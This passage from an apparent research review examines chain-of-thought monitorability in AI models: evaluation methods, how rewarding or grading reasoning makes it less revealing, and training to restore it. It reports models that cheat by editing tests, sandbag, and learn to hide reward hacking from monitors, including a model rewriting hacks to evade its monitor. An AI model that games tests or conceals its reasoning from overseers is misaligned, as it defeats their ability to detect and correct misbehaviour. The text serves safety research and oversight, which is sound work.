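Other developers can now run the same tests. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the released evaluations to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size whose full chain of thought is available. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tasks.

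The release also corrected a mistake in how OpenAI had handled noise. A monitor can't detect the influence of a hint that has no influence, so OpenAI had always dropped questions where the target behaviour was no more common with the hint than without it. But with only 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, chance alone produces an apparent rise on about half of the questions where the hint does nothing, so the old rule kept those questions.

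Guan and colleagues split the answers at random. They use 18 answers from each group of 30 to decide whether a question qualifies, which requires the rise to exceed 1.96 times its estimated standard error. They calculate the score from the other 12 in each group, so lucky samples among the first 18 can't inflate it. If they had only required a larger rise, the questions that passed would tend to be the ones with lucky samples, and the hint would look more powerful than it was. If fewer than 10% of questions qualify, OpenAI doesn't report a result.

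This changed how OpenAI interpreted one of its own experiments. Late in a large reinforcement learning run, the hints in a sandbagging test had almost stopped working. Many of the remaining wrong answers weren't the ones the hints suggested, and the monitor was marked down for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened. Monitorability therefore seemed to fall, as if the model were learning to hide that it was answering wrongly on purpose. Under the new rule, too few questions qualify from about step 600 onwards, and the apparent decline disappears from the results.

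A developer who had trusted the original graph might have abandoned a harmless training method. But the correction doesn't show that monitorability held up, because the test is inconclusive from step 600 onward. Readers of a system card should likewise treat a missing score as inconclusive.

### Legibility and coverage, a cheaper alternative

All these tests take some effort to build, and many of them work only if the model misbehaves or responds to a hint. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a simpler check that needs neither. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer.

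Their examples use a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, where the task is to find the longest side:

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full working in English, with the theorem named | 4 | 4 |
| Full working in German, though the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| Only the last step, that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

The German case scores zero because Emmons and colleagues assume that the person who asked the question will be the first to check the reasoning. An AI monitor could easily read the German, so they describe their measure as a lower bound on monitorability.

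They score the model's reasoning only on hard problems that it gets right. On an easy problem, the model may not have needed the reasoning it wrote. On a problem it gets wrong, messy reasoning may only mean that the model was confused.

The researchers tested the grader by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered the legibility scores, and removing an important step lowered coverage. The five models they then evaluated all scored highly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, and the lowest, Qwen3 235B, got 97.3% and 95.3%.

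With scores this high, the measure is more useful for flagging problems than for ranking models. The scores also depend on the grader. When Emmons and colleagues repeated the test with a different Gemini model as the grader, the results were broadly similar, but Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%, a drop about twice the original gap between Qwen3 and the next model.

Because the grader can work on reasoning a developer already has, the developer could run this check on every saved version of a model. It would show if the text turned into gibberish or started skipping steps. But it wouldn't show whether a monitor could catch the model cheating, since the questions don't involve cheating. Monitoring needs readable and complete reasoning on hard problems, but OpenAI's tests are still necessary to find out whether monitoring works.

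### From a score to the effect of a decision

To find out why a score changed, a developer needs a comparison, and the more convincing comparisons cost more.

The best evidence comes from matched runs, such as the earlier pair of models that differed only in a length penalty. Both models need the same tests and monitor. Starting both from the same saved version is cheaper because only the later part of training is repeated, but even that can be very expensive for the largest models.

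The main difficulty is chance variation between training runs. Suppose a model trained with a length penalty scores 0.70 and an otherwise identical model trained without it scores 0.75. If two runs of the same recipe can differ by 0.04, the gap of 0.05 is weak evidence that the penalty made a difference, and only more runs can show whether it did. OpenAI had this problem when it compared models of different sizes. It trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model was clearly off the trend, possibly by chance.

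The developer also has to decide what to hold constant. OpenAI found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable, so a length penalty may reduce monitorability just by shortening the reasoning. If the developer adjusts the models trained with and without the penalty to produce equally long chains of thought, the difference in monitorability may disappear, even though the penalty will make the released model harder to monitor. For a release decision, the relevant comparison is at the settings customers and staff will use. Comparing the models at equal length or equal capability helps explain the result.

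Developers can study the same question with small-scale ablations, which remove or change one part of training in much smaller models to see what it does. These take little enough compute to repeat many times, so the results depend less on chance, but the effect may be different in a large model. A small model may not use its chain of thought very effectively, while a large one can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Testing several sizes helps show whether the effect changes with scale. If a length penalty reduces monitorability more with each increase in size, a mild effect in the small models could become serious in a large one.

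Developers can also score checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during a single training run. OpenAI did this for two of its large reinforcement learning runs, and Xiong and colleagues similarly tracked g-mean² for two smaller models. Since the checkpoints already exist, the only extra work is testing them. Developers can see roughly when a decline began and look for a change in the data or rewards at that point.

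But during training the model becomes more capable, its chains of thought get longer or shorter, and it may misbehave more or less often. The sandbagging error arose from a change in how often the model misbehaved. If monitorability really declines, a sensible next step would be to return to the checkpoint before the decline, remove the suspected cause and train again from there. Comparing the two runs would then be a small matched experiment.

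OpenAI used both methods after its graders accidentally read chains of thought. The reviewer who assessed that investigation for Redwood Research concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. That is a good result for a retrospective study, but it suggests that even a careful study can leave some doubt.

Comparing a new model with the previous one is the easiest option, and the one outsiders usually see. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes one such comparison, OpenAI's report that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models. This kind of comparison can reveal a problem but not its cause, and it is valid only if the developer tests both models the same way, so it was useful that OpenAI rescored older models with the new filter.

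Comparing models from different companies, as the Beam report does, provides even weaker evidence about any one training decision, but it can show whether a model is unusual for its size.

### How far the scores can be trusted

A monitorability score partly reflects the monitor's ability. Xiong and colleagues treat monitorability as a property of the model, independent of any particular monitor, but they have to use a monitor to measure it. A monitor may also fail through poor judgement, even when the agent has hidden nothing from it. For example, METR saw monitors identify an agent's secret task but judge it not suspicious enough to flag.

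Developers can deal with much of this by using the same monitor for every model in a comparison and repeating the test with a second monitor. If both monitors find a decline, the cause is probably in the model. Developers should also report results for the monitor they actually use, because a decline in the research score matters less if a better monitor makes up for it.

The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. OpenAI acknowledges that each evaluation covers only one aspect of reasoning and that many kinds of behaviour remain untested. Some tests also barely distinguish between models. When Van Deventer and colleagues tested 12 models, most scores were near the top on two of the tests and near the bottom on Scruples.

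An average can hide a serious failure as well. If a model's score on one of 13 evaluations fell from 0.9 to 0.3 and nothing else changed, the average would drop by less than 0.05. Publishing each result separately would reveal the drop, but the filter may still keep different questions for different models, because a hint that sways one model may not affect another. Researchers could limit the comparison to questions that qualify for both models, but they would then have fewer questions.

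The tests are less informative for better-behaved models. If a model hardly ever cheats, a monitor has few cases to catch, so chance affects the result more. OpenAI can still use its tests of ordinary problem-solving, but it says nobody knows how well they predict whether a monitor would catch real misbehaviour.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested and reason more openly or more carefully than they would in real use. OpenAI lists this among the weaknesses of its suite. A matched comparison gives some protection, because the difference between the two versions may still be informative if both recognize the tests equally often. That protection fails if the training change made one version better at recognizing tests. More realistic tasks would help, as would checking the scores against misbehaviour that monitors find or miss in real use.

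Proxies such as CoT controllability can change while monitorability stays the same. OpenAI tracks controllability as an early warning, reasoning that a model that can reshape its chain of thought might use that ability to evade a monitor. Van Deventer and colleagues found no consistent relationship between controllability and monitorability across their 12 models.

On the physics process test, models that were better at adding things to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be more monitorable, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.74. Models that were better at leaving out a given word tended to be less monitorable, with a correlation of −0.55. On Scruples, every kind of control correlated with higher monitorability. These results come from twelve models, which are too few to establish much, and none of the models was trying to evade a monitor.

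One possible explanation is that many of the control tasks require a change from the very first word of the reasoning. A model may fail them only because it always opens in the same way, which has little bearing on whether it could omit an incriminating detail later. Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting the ability to omit details separately from other kinds of control. A rise in overall controllability is a good reason for a developer to investigate, but it isn't evidence that monitors have stopped working.

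Finally, once a score affects release decisions, developers have a reason to improve the score itself. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their score, because a model could learn to write text that scores well without revealing any more about its behaviour. Bakker and Anwar argue that developers should optimize monitorability explicitly, just as they train models to behave well. But the two positions are fairly close, because Bakker and Anwar's extra training stage involves no monitor, and they use separate monitoring tests to see whether it helped. Their approach is safe only as long as those tests stay out of training.

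That is difficult to guarantee with public tests, which can end up in training data by accident. A developer can also turn a score into a target without training on it, by trying twenty versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Some of that version's advantage will be luck, which is also why OpenAI's filter needed separate samples for choosing questions and scoring them. To correct for this, the developer, or preferably an outside evaluator, can hold back a set of tests and use it only on the chosen version.

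## How reward during training affects what the chain of thought reveals

The case for evaluating development decisions assumes that they change how much the chain of thought reveals. Researchers have tested this assumption for reward in experiments, and the effect depends largely on how directly the reward acts on the reasoning. A grader may score the chain of thought itself, only the output, which the same weights produce, or only whether the answer is right.

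### Putting a CoT monitor into the reward

OpenAI published the best-known experiment on direct pressure in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first monitored a frontier model while it trained on coding tasks. The model found two ways to cheat that worked on almost every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the test software skip them. The researchers could find both afterwards with a plain text search, so they knew which cases a monitor had missed. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 60% of this cheating when it read only the agent's actions and 95% when it also read the chain of thought.

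A developer with a monitor that good might want to penalize the model whenever the monitor flags it. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They gave it small codebases with failing tests and told it not to edit the tests, although it could still edit them. They counted an attempt as cheating if all the tests passed but at least one failed after they undid the model's changes to the tests.

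When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more as training went on. It wrote openly about the cheating, and by the halfway point a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case. In a second run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing.

| What the model does | Tests pass? | Monitor flags it? | Reward |
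|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code | Yes | No | Full |
| Cheats and writes about it | Yes | Yes | None |
| Cheats without writing about it | Yes | No | Full |
| Fails | No | No | None |

Open and silent cheating differ only in whether the chain of thought admits it, so a model that cheats can get the full reward by leaving the admission out. When a real repair is hard, this may also be easier to learn than making the repair.

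Suppose a model cheats openly in 60 of 100 attempts, cheats silently in 5 and repairs the code in 35. The penalty removes the reward from the 60 open cheats. Of the 40 attempts still rewarded, one in eight is a silent cheat, and training reinforces these cheats along with the repairs.

Early in training, the model trained with the penalty produced more genuine solutions than the one trained without it and cheated no more often. Later, it still solved more tasks honestly and cheated less overall. But it cheated at what Baker and colleagues call "a fairly high rate", and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical chain of thought, the model considered a few possible fixes and some files to check, then edited a test so that it would pass.

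The researchers also tried using the monitor to filter solutions rather than train the models. Each model had up to 32 attempts at a task, and the researchers kept the first one the monitor accepted. About a quarter of the way into training, cheating among the accepted solutions began to rise quickly for the model trained with the penalty, while it stayed low for the model trained without it. By the middle of training, the model trained without the penalty often couldn't produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. This failure is informative because it shows the developer that the model cheats, so they can fix the tasks. With the model trained with the penalty, the developer would see passing tests and no warnings from the monitor.

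In ordinary training, developers can't measure when silent cheating begins, so they can't reliably stop before it takes over. Baker and colleagues could see when it began only because they had built tasks with a known way to cheat. They therefore suggest leaving the chain of thought unrestricted, even if the model ends up somewhat less capable or more expensive. They call this drawback a monitorability tax.

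Two features of the experiment made it easier for the model to cheat undetected. Editing a test takes very little reasoning, and the monitor used in the reward didn't see the model's actions, whereas a full-context monitor could have seen the edited test. More complex cheating might be hard to carry out without writing some of it down, though Baker and colleagues expect more capable models to get better at this.

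A test in Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much the amount of pressure on a monitor matters. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to make the hacking harder for the monitor to notice. After a single rewrite, every hack still triggered a severe alert. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer did. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. A developer that trained against its own monitor would be applying similar pressure.

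### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic did apply direct pressure by mistake. According to the same update, a technical error let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error was confined to office work, a small set of science and engineering problems, and tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. In some cases, the chain of thought was visible to a preference model, which scores responses by how good people would find them. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

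Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Opus 4, apparently because staff had never decided whether to avoid doing so.

It was not the last either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes later estimates from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic put the share of affected episodes at 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than the one from April, possibly because it counts only episodes that Anthropic then trained on. Anthropic also admits that it has more than once believed it had removed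 nearly all the leaks and then found others. Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, reports that the 2.7% is a lower bound and that new controls are meant to bring leakage below 0.1%.

In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, though some results were reassuring. The model did just as well at maths when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't storing useful information in the exact wording. It could also solve much longer maths problems with a chain of thought than without one. Neither result addresses the main worry, that the model had learned to leave out whatever a grader would dislike.

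SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, comes closer. thezvi reports that by August Anthropic believed the leak had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in that test, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. If Anthropic is right, exposing about one episode in twenty was enough to damage monitorability in a frontier model. Without a matched run, however, it is hard to separate the effect of the leak from the effects of other changes between Claude models.

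In an appendix to the Redwood post, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the accidents are the main problem. He guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that most of the difference comes from ordinary training. He thinks Claude doesn't sharply separate its thinking from its output, so training pressure on one also affects the other. He expects this pressure to reduce mainly the reasoning a model writes out by habit, and to do little to improve its ability to solve hard problems silently. If so, the pressure would mainly make it harder to detect misbehaviour that takes little thought, for which monitors already have the least evidence.

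In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI because it seemed to have kept its chains of thought out of the reward. That was too generous, since OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake, as described earlier. But OpenAI's investigation removed most of the extra concern about the models involved, whereas Anthropic came to believe that its leak had done real damage. So knowing that graders read the reasoning is not enough to predict how much harm resulted.

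Finding a leak is much easier than measuring its effect. Redwood suggests having someone read exactly what the graders received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes have a leak, this check has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing all of them, but if only 0.01% do, it will miss them 99 times out of 100. To find rare leaks, a developer can automatically rewrite the chain of thought in many episodes, leave everything else alone, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to build. Checking for leaks would probably take the least work of anything a duty to evaluate monitorability might include.

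### Developers that grade reasoning on purpose

Some developers of open-weight models grade the chain of thought deliberately. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, and in a later stage used a harmlessness grader that read both the reasoning and the answer. MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model. M1 learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward long text, so MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model. Moonshot AI penalized length so strongly when training Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning runs to a paragraph at most.

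Besides using reinforcement learning, developers also shape a model's reasoning by training it on selected examples. DeepSeek did this after R1's first round of reinforcement learning, removing chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Alibaba did it for Qwen3 before reinforcement learning started, removing examples that contained guesswork, contradicted the final answer or made no sense.

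Removing reasoning that contradicts the answer may well help monitors, but a filter that rejects reasoning about cheating could make monitoring harder. If some examples contain cheating that the developer hasn't noticed, the filter will discard those in which the model admits it and keep those in which it doesn't. The next model then learns from examples in which a model cheats without saying so, even though the developer never applied a reward to its chain of thought.

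The developers of other open-weight models, such as GLM-4.5 and Llama Nemotron, don't make clear whether their graders read the reasoning. If one of these models is hard to monitor, outsiders have little way to tell whether direct pressure on its reasoning was the cause.

### How grading only the output can change the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) shows two ways that penalizing only bad outputs can make the chain of thought less revealing, even when the developer hides it from every grader.

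One way reward can affect what the chain of thought reveals is through generalization. Suppose a grader penalizes a coding agent whenever its final message mentions a shortcut. Training adjusts the weights so that the model writes fewer such sentences. The model uses the same weights to write its chain of thought, so it may stop mentioning shortcuts there as well.

Rewarding innocent-sounding outputs can also make the reasoning sound more innocent, because the model generates each token based on everything before it. An output that follows innocent-sounding reasoning is more likely to sound innocent too, and so to earn more reward. The training algorithm then reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning.

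Made-up numbers show how this can build up even when the grader reads only the output. Suppose half of a model's attempts have candid reasoning and half have innocent-sounding reasoning. The grader passes 60% of the candid attempts and 90% of the innocent-sounding ones, so innocent-sounding reasoning makes up 60% of the attempts that pass. If the model learns to imitate the passing attempts, that share rises to 69% after a second round and 77% after a third.

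The paper introduces two mitigations for these effects and reports that they give a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training does. Because monitorability can suffer even when graders never see the chain of thought, it isn't enough for a developer to promise not to grade reasoning. The developer also needs to know which behaviors its output graders penalize and whether the model still engages in them.

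Bakker and Anwar cite a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues, which found that obfuscation learned from output supervision can carry over to unseen tasks. That makes Greenblatt's guess about Claude more plausible, although nobody has shown that this happened with Claude.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Much of the reinforcement learning for reasoning models uses verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the answer is correct and not on how the answer or the reasoning looks. OpenAI expects such training to favour the reasoning that is most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. If a model starts out thinking in ordinary language, useful reasoning will often be readable.

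The evidence from large models is fairly reassuring. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale they tested, although their sandbagging test became inconclusive late in training. But they followed only two large runs, and a decline too gradual to notice in either could add up over several generations of models.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the training data makes a difference. They trained separate copies of two small models (4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters) on maths, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. Instruction-following tasks reward a model for meeting explicit requirements in the prompt. The reward depended only on correct answers and the right format. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models.

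| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction-following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Everything except instruction-following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several scores is partly luck. Some losses also don't show up in the averages. When the larger model trained only on science, it became significantly less monitorable on the code and sandbagging tests.

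Adding instruction-following at the end of training also helped. Models trained on everything else and then on instruction-following for 600 steps reached peak scores of 0.64 and 0.57, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for models that were never trained on it. However, the first group also had more training in total. In some domains, the models became less monitorable as they got better at the tasks.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the models giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt. The answers did not become more dependent on the reasoning. This limits what a developer can conclude from the gains, because most of the tests measure whether a monitor can detect the influence of a hint in the prompt. A model that pays more attention to the prompt may mention the hint more often without becoming more likely to write about its own plan to cheat.

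The gains were also smaller when the researchers let the models write longer reasoning during training, and negligible when the training problems were very hard. Frontier developers train on hard problems with long chains of thought, so they shouldn't count on the same benefit.

### When the two rewards conflict

Pressure on the chain of thought ruined monitorability in OpenAI's coding experiment, but other researchers have applied such pressure and found that the reasoning stayed readable. In 2026 a group at Google DeepMind that included Rohin Shah proposed that the outcome depends on whether the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the answer.

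One analysis starts from the observation that current models tend to write out the important steps when they solve hard problems. It splits the total reward into two parts. One depends on the chain of thought and affects which words the model writes there. The other depends on the output and affects which computations the model carries out to get the right result. Monitorability gets worse when no chain of thought can both earn the first part and describe the computation that earns the second.

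| Relation between the rewards | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | The model loses reward for writing about cheating, but cheating is how it passes the tests | Falls |
| Orthogonal | The model earns reward for writing its reasoning in capital letters | None |
| Aligned | The model earns reward for valid steps, which also lead to right answers | Improves |

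If a model loses reward whenever its chain of thought says it is going to cheat, it has to stop either cheating or saying so to avoid the penalty. A requirement to write in capitals doesn't create this pressure, because the model can meet it and still say that it is going to cheat.

The researchers tested their predictions on two tasks. In one, a model had to insert a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model kept track of a series of coin flips. The researchers tried a range of rewards for the reasoning, each classified in advance as in conflict, orthogonal or aligned. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. On the coin-flip task, one conflicting reward was a length penalty. The model still had to track the flips, so it used abbreviations that made its reasoning ambiguous.

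They also found that models had much more trouble learning to satisfy conflicting rewards, so some earlier studies may have found no obfuscation because the pressure was too weak or training stopped too soon. This finding also fits the early phase of OpenAI's experiment, when the penalty seemed only to help.

The account is useful because a developer can apply it before training. DeepSeek's language reward, for example, looks orthogonal, because a model can describe any plan in one language. A harmlessness grader that reads the reasoning is riskier, because it creates a conflict when the rewarded answer depends on reasoning the grader would penalize. There is no conflict when the model can earn its reward with harmless reasoning and a harmless answer.

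Whether two rewards conflict also depends on the tasks. If a coding task offers no way to cheat, a penalty for writing about cheating doesn't reduce the model's reward or hide any cheating. But developers don't know which of their tasks a model can cheat on. OpenAI learned about the two widespread hacks in its frontier run only after the model had found them. A developer might classify a penalty as harmless in good faith, but the rewards would start to conflict if the model discovered a shortcut halfway through training.

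A penalty on the output can spill over and act much like a penalty on the chain of thought. The account does not cover this effect either, because it predicts no harm when no grader reads the chain of thought and there is no reward on the reasoning to classify. A cautious developer could classify every output penalty as if it also applied to the chain of thought, and test the training runs in which that would create a conflict.

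The evidence so far comes from two simple tasks, and the account mainly covers cases where the model has to write out the important computation. It can't predict what happens to reasoning the model didn't need to write out. The account is a good way to decide which training choices to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

### Training models to reveal more

If reward can make the chain of thought less revealing, it may also be able to make it more revealing. Bakker and Anwar note that earlier attempts to do this by rewarding the model whenever a monitor correctly predicted its behaviour brought only limited and inconsistent gains. A yes-or-no signal from a monitor carries little information about what the model should change.

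In their own method, the monitor-free training stage mentioned earlier, the reward depends on how predictable the chain of thought makes the output. For each prompt, the model produces several attempts. The method then takes one attempt's output and calculates how probable the model finds it after each of the chains of thought in the group:

score = (1 / length of output) × log(probability after its own chain of thought ÷ average probability after all of them)

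Suppose the model makes four attempts and gives the first output a probability of 0.8 after the chain of thought that led to it and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average probability is 0.35, and the ratio of 0.8 to that average is about 2.3, so the score is positive. If the output were equally probable after all four chains of thought, the ratio would be 1 and the score would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about which output would follow.

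Bakker and Anwar make two additions. They concentrate the reward on the least informative chains of thought, so the model can't raise its average by improving those that are already informative. They also limit how much the model's output after a given chain of thought can change. Without that limit, the model could raise its score by using harmless phrases as a private code for particular outputs.

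The method can work in two ways. The model may keep doing the same thing but write about it more openly, which Bakker and Anwar call revelation. Or it may change both its reasoning and its behaviour, which they call replacement. Both happened in two models that had learned to hide misbehaviour. One had been trained against a monitor and had learned to write code that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones. The other had been trained on synthetic documents that taught it to deny product defects to customers and described a monitor that would get the model shut down.

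| | Coding model, before | Coding model, after | Customer-service model, before | Customer-service model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Misbehaves and escapes the monitor | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The last row, the misbehaviour rate multiplied by the share of misbehaviour the monitor missed, is probably the most useful for a developer. Both models became much safer to use, largely because they misbehaved less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining hacks. When Bakker and Anwar removed the limit on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks but also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other attempts, up from 2.9%.

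They also tried to undo the effects of a length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The penalty had lowered the model's score for legible and complete reasoning on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the savings in tokens. On a set of competition maths problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. A developer could therefore keep most of the token savings while recovering some of the lost monitorability.

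*Learning to Be Monitored* describes a more targeted approach. Yale researchers built pairs of prompts that differ only in an added influence, such as a suggested answer or a reason to deceive, and trained three models to write about that influence. The first method trains the model to imitate good examples that a copy of itself wrote with extra guidance. The second corrects the model's own reasoning token by token, using a copy with the same kind of guidance. The third is reinforcement learning with a monitor's judgment as part of the reward.

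Three monitors judged each of the nine trained models. The score rose in all 27 combinations of model and monitor. The largest gain was from 46 to 76 out of 100, for a Mistral model after reinforcement learning, and the smallest was 0.01, for one of the Qwen models.

### Whether the added text is really informative

Such training might teach a model to write reasoning that only looks informative. That would make things worse, because people would trust the monitor more even though it missed as much as before.

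Bakker and Anwar's method is open to a version of this objection. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and others, shows that monitoring only works if the chain of thought contains information about the output and the monitor can extract that information and use it correctly. *Learning to Be Monitored* points out that the information may also be irrelevant to what the monitor needs. For example, a coding agent could raise its score by drafting its code in the chain of thought. The draft would predict the output very well, but a monitor that reads actions already sees the code and lacks the reason for it.

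Monitors did catch more in the two misbehaving models, which counts against the objection. Bakker and Anwar also tested whether the model's reasoning had more influence on its answers, by looking for passages that noticeably changed the probability of the final answer. For the model trained with the length penalty, the share of chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 37% to 42%. The margins of error overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence.

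The Yale team's reinforcement learning is more exposed to false explanations, because its reward depends on a monitor's judgment. The model gets 4 points if it does what the added influence pushes it to do and its reasoning names that influence as the cause. It loses 2 points if it does only one of these, and gets nothing if it does neither. The scheme doesn't check whether the influence was the cause, so a model that would have picked option C anyway still gets 4 points for crediting a hint that favoured C.

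More troublingly, the same scheme rewards open deception over honesty. When the influence is a reason to deceive, a model that deceives and admits it in its reasoning gets 4 points, while one that answers honestly and never considers deceiving gets none. This may be acceptable in research on monitoring, but a developer who used the method on a model for release would need to check that the model hadn't become more willing to deceive.

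The Yale team does provide a way to detect some false progress. In the earlier example, a hint for option C accounted for at least 30 of 50 answers. A monitor that flagged 24 of the 50 scored 0.8, on the generous assumption that all 24 were among those 30. On the least generous assumption, the model would have given 20 of the flagged answers without the hint, so the monitor caught only 4 of the 30 and its score falls to 0.13. The available data don't show where the true score lies between 0.13 and 0.8.

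The lower, strict score also rose after training in 26 of the 27 combinations, so the gains are less likely to come only from the generous assumption. But for one Qwen model on logic problems with a suggested answer, the generous score rose by 12 points while the strict score fell by 6. A developer who published only the generous score would have reported an improvement that may not exist.

Neither method has been tested on a model that tries to hide something after the training. The Yale team didn't test its models under instructions to conceal their reasoning or evade a monitor. Bakker and Anwar repaired models that had learned to misbehave in controlled experiments, and it is unclear whether the repair would work on failures that arise on their own in stronger models. They also leave open whether the gains would survive further training, so a developer that resumed ordinary reinforcement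 learning after a repair would have to measure the model's monitorability again.

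## How scale, training data and architecture affect monitorability

A developer can produce a model that is harder to monitor even if no reward depends on its chain of thought. The cause may be a larger network, different training data, or an architecture that does more computation before producing each word. Pachocki and an OpenAI team studied these choices in the November 2026 paper mentioned earlier.

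The team tracked no-CoT capability and CoT controllability instead of monitorability itself. To get past a CoT monitor, a model has to either do the incriminating reasoning without writing it down or disguise what it writes. No-CoT capability limits how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten. CoT controllability gives some idea of how well it could disguise or omit the rest.

| Development decision | What the team found |
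|---|---|
| Pretraining a model that predicts text better | No-CoT capability rises |
| Changing the architecture | Some changes raise no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | CoT controllability can rise |
| Training on text that models wrote | CoT controllability can rise |

The team concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. That is awkward for OpenAI, which calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases and has so far relied partly on chains of thought to provide it.

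The team also calls both measures imperfect proxies, which fits the weak link Van Deventer and colleagues found between controllability and monitorability. The November results are therefore better evidence of which way monitorability is changing than of how much any one decision reduces it.

### Better prediction and silent reasoning

Developers judge pretraining largely by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

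perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the model's perplexity is 4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Larger networks and better data lower perplexity, and models with lower perplexity are generally more capable.

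More pretraining also seems to let a model do more reasoning without writing it out, probably because people publish their results and leave out most of their thinking. When the training data contains "17 × 24 =" followed by the answer without the working, a model predicts the next token better if it can calculate 408 in a single pass. Pretraining rewards this kind of silent calculation billions of times before developers train the model to reason in writing.

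draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that the perplexity of a pretrained model correlates strongly with what its finished version can do without a chain of thought. The note expresses this ability as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for the hardest tasks the model can manage silently.

Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary of the note written by an AI, puts an internal OpenAI model's estimated horizon at 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, and says the trend would reach an hour in 2027. That forecast is uncertain because a model at 15 minutes would have to double its horizon twice to reach an hour, while one at 50 would be nearly there. Another check covered 25 open-weight models.

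A correlation across models can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other things that change with it, such as size, data and later training. This hardly matters for a forecast, since developers improve all of these together, but it matters more to a developer who hopes to find a training recipe that lowers perplexity without increasing silent ability. The evidence from draganover doesn't rule out such a recipe but gives no reason to expect one.

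OpenAI and Anthropic have released perplexity scores for their pretrained models. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity scores relate to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. This would take almost no extra work for a developer that already runs both tests.

### Testing a model without its chain of thought

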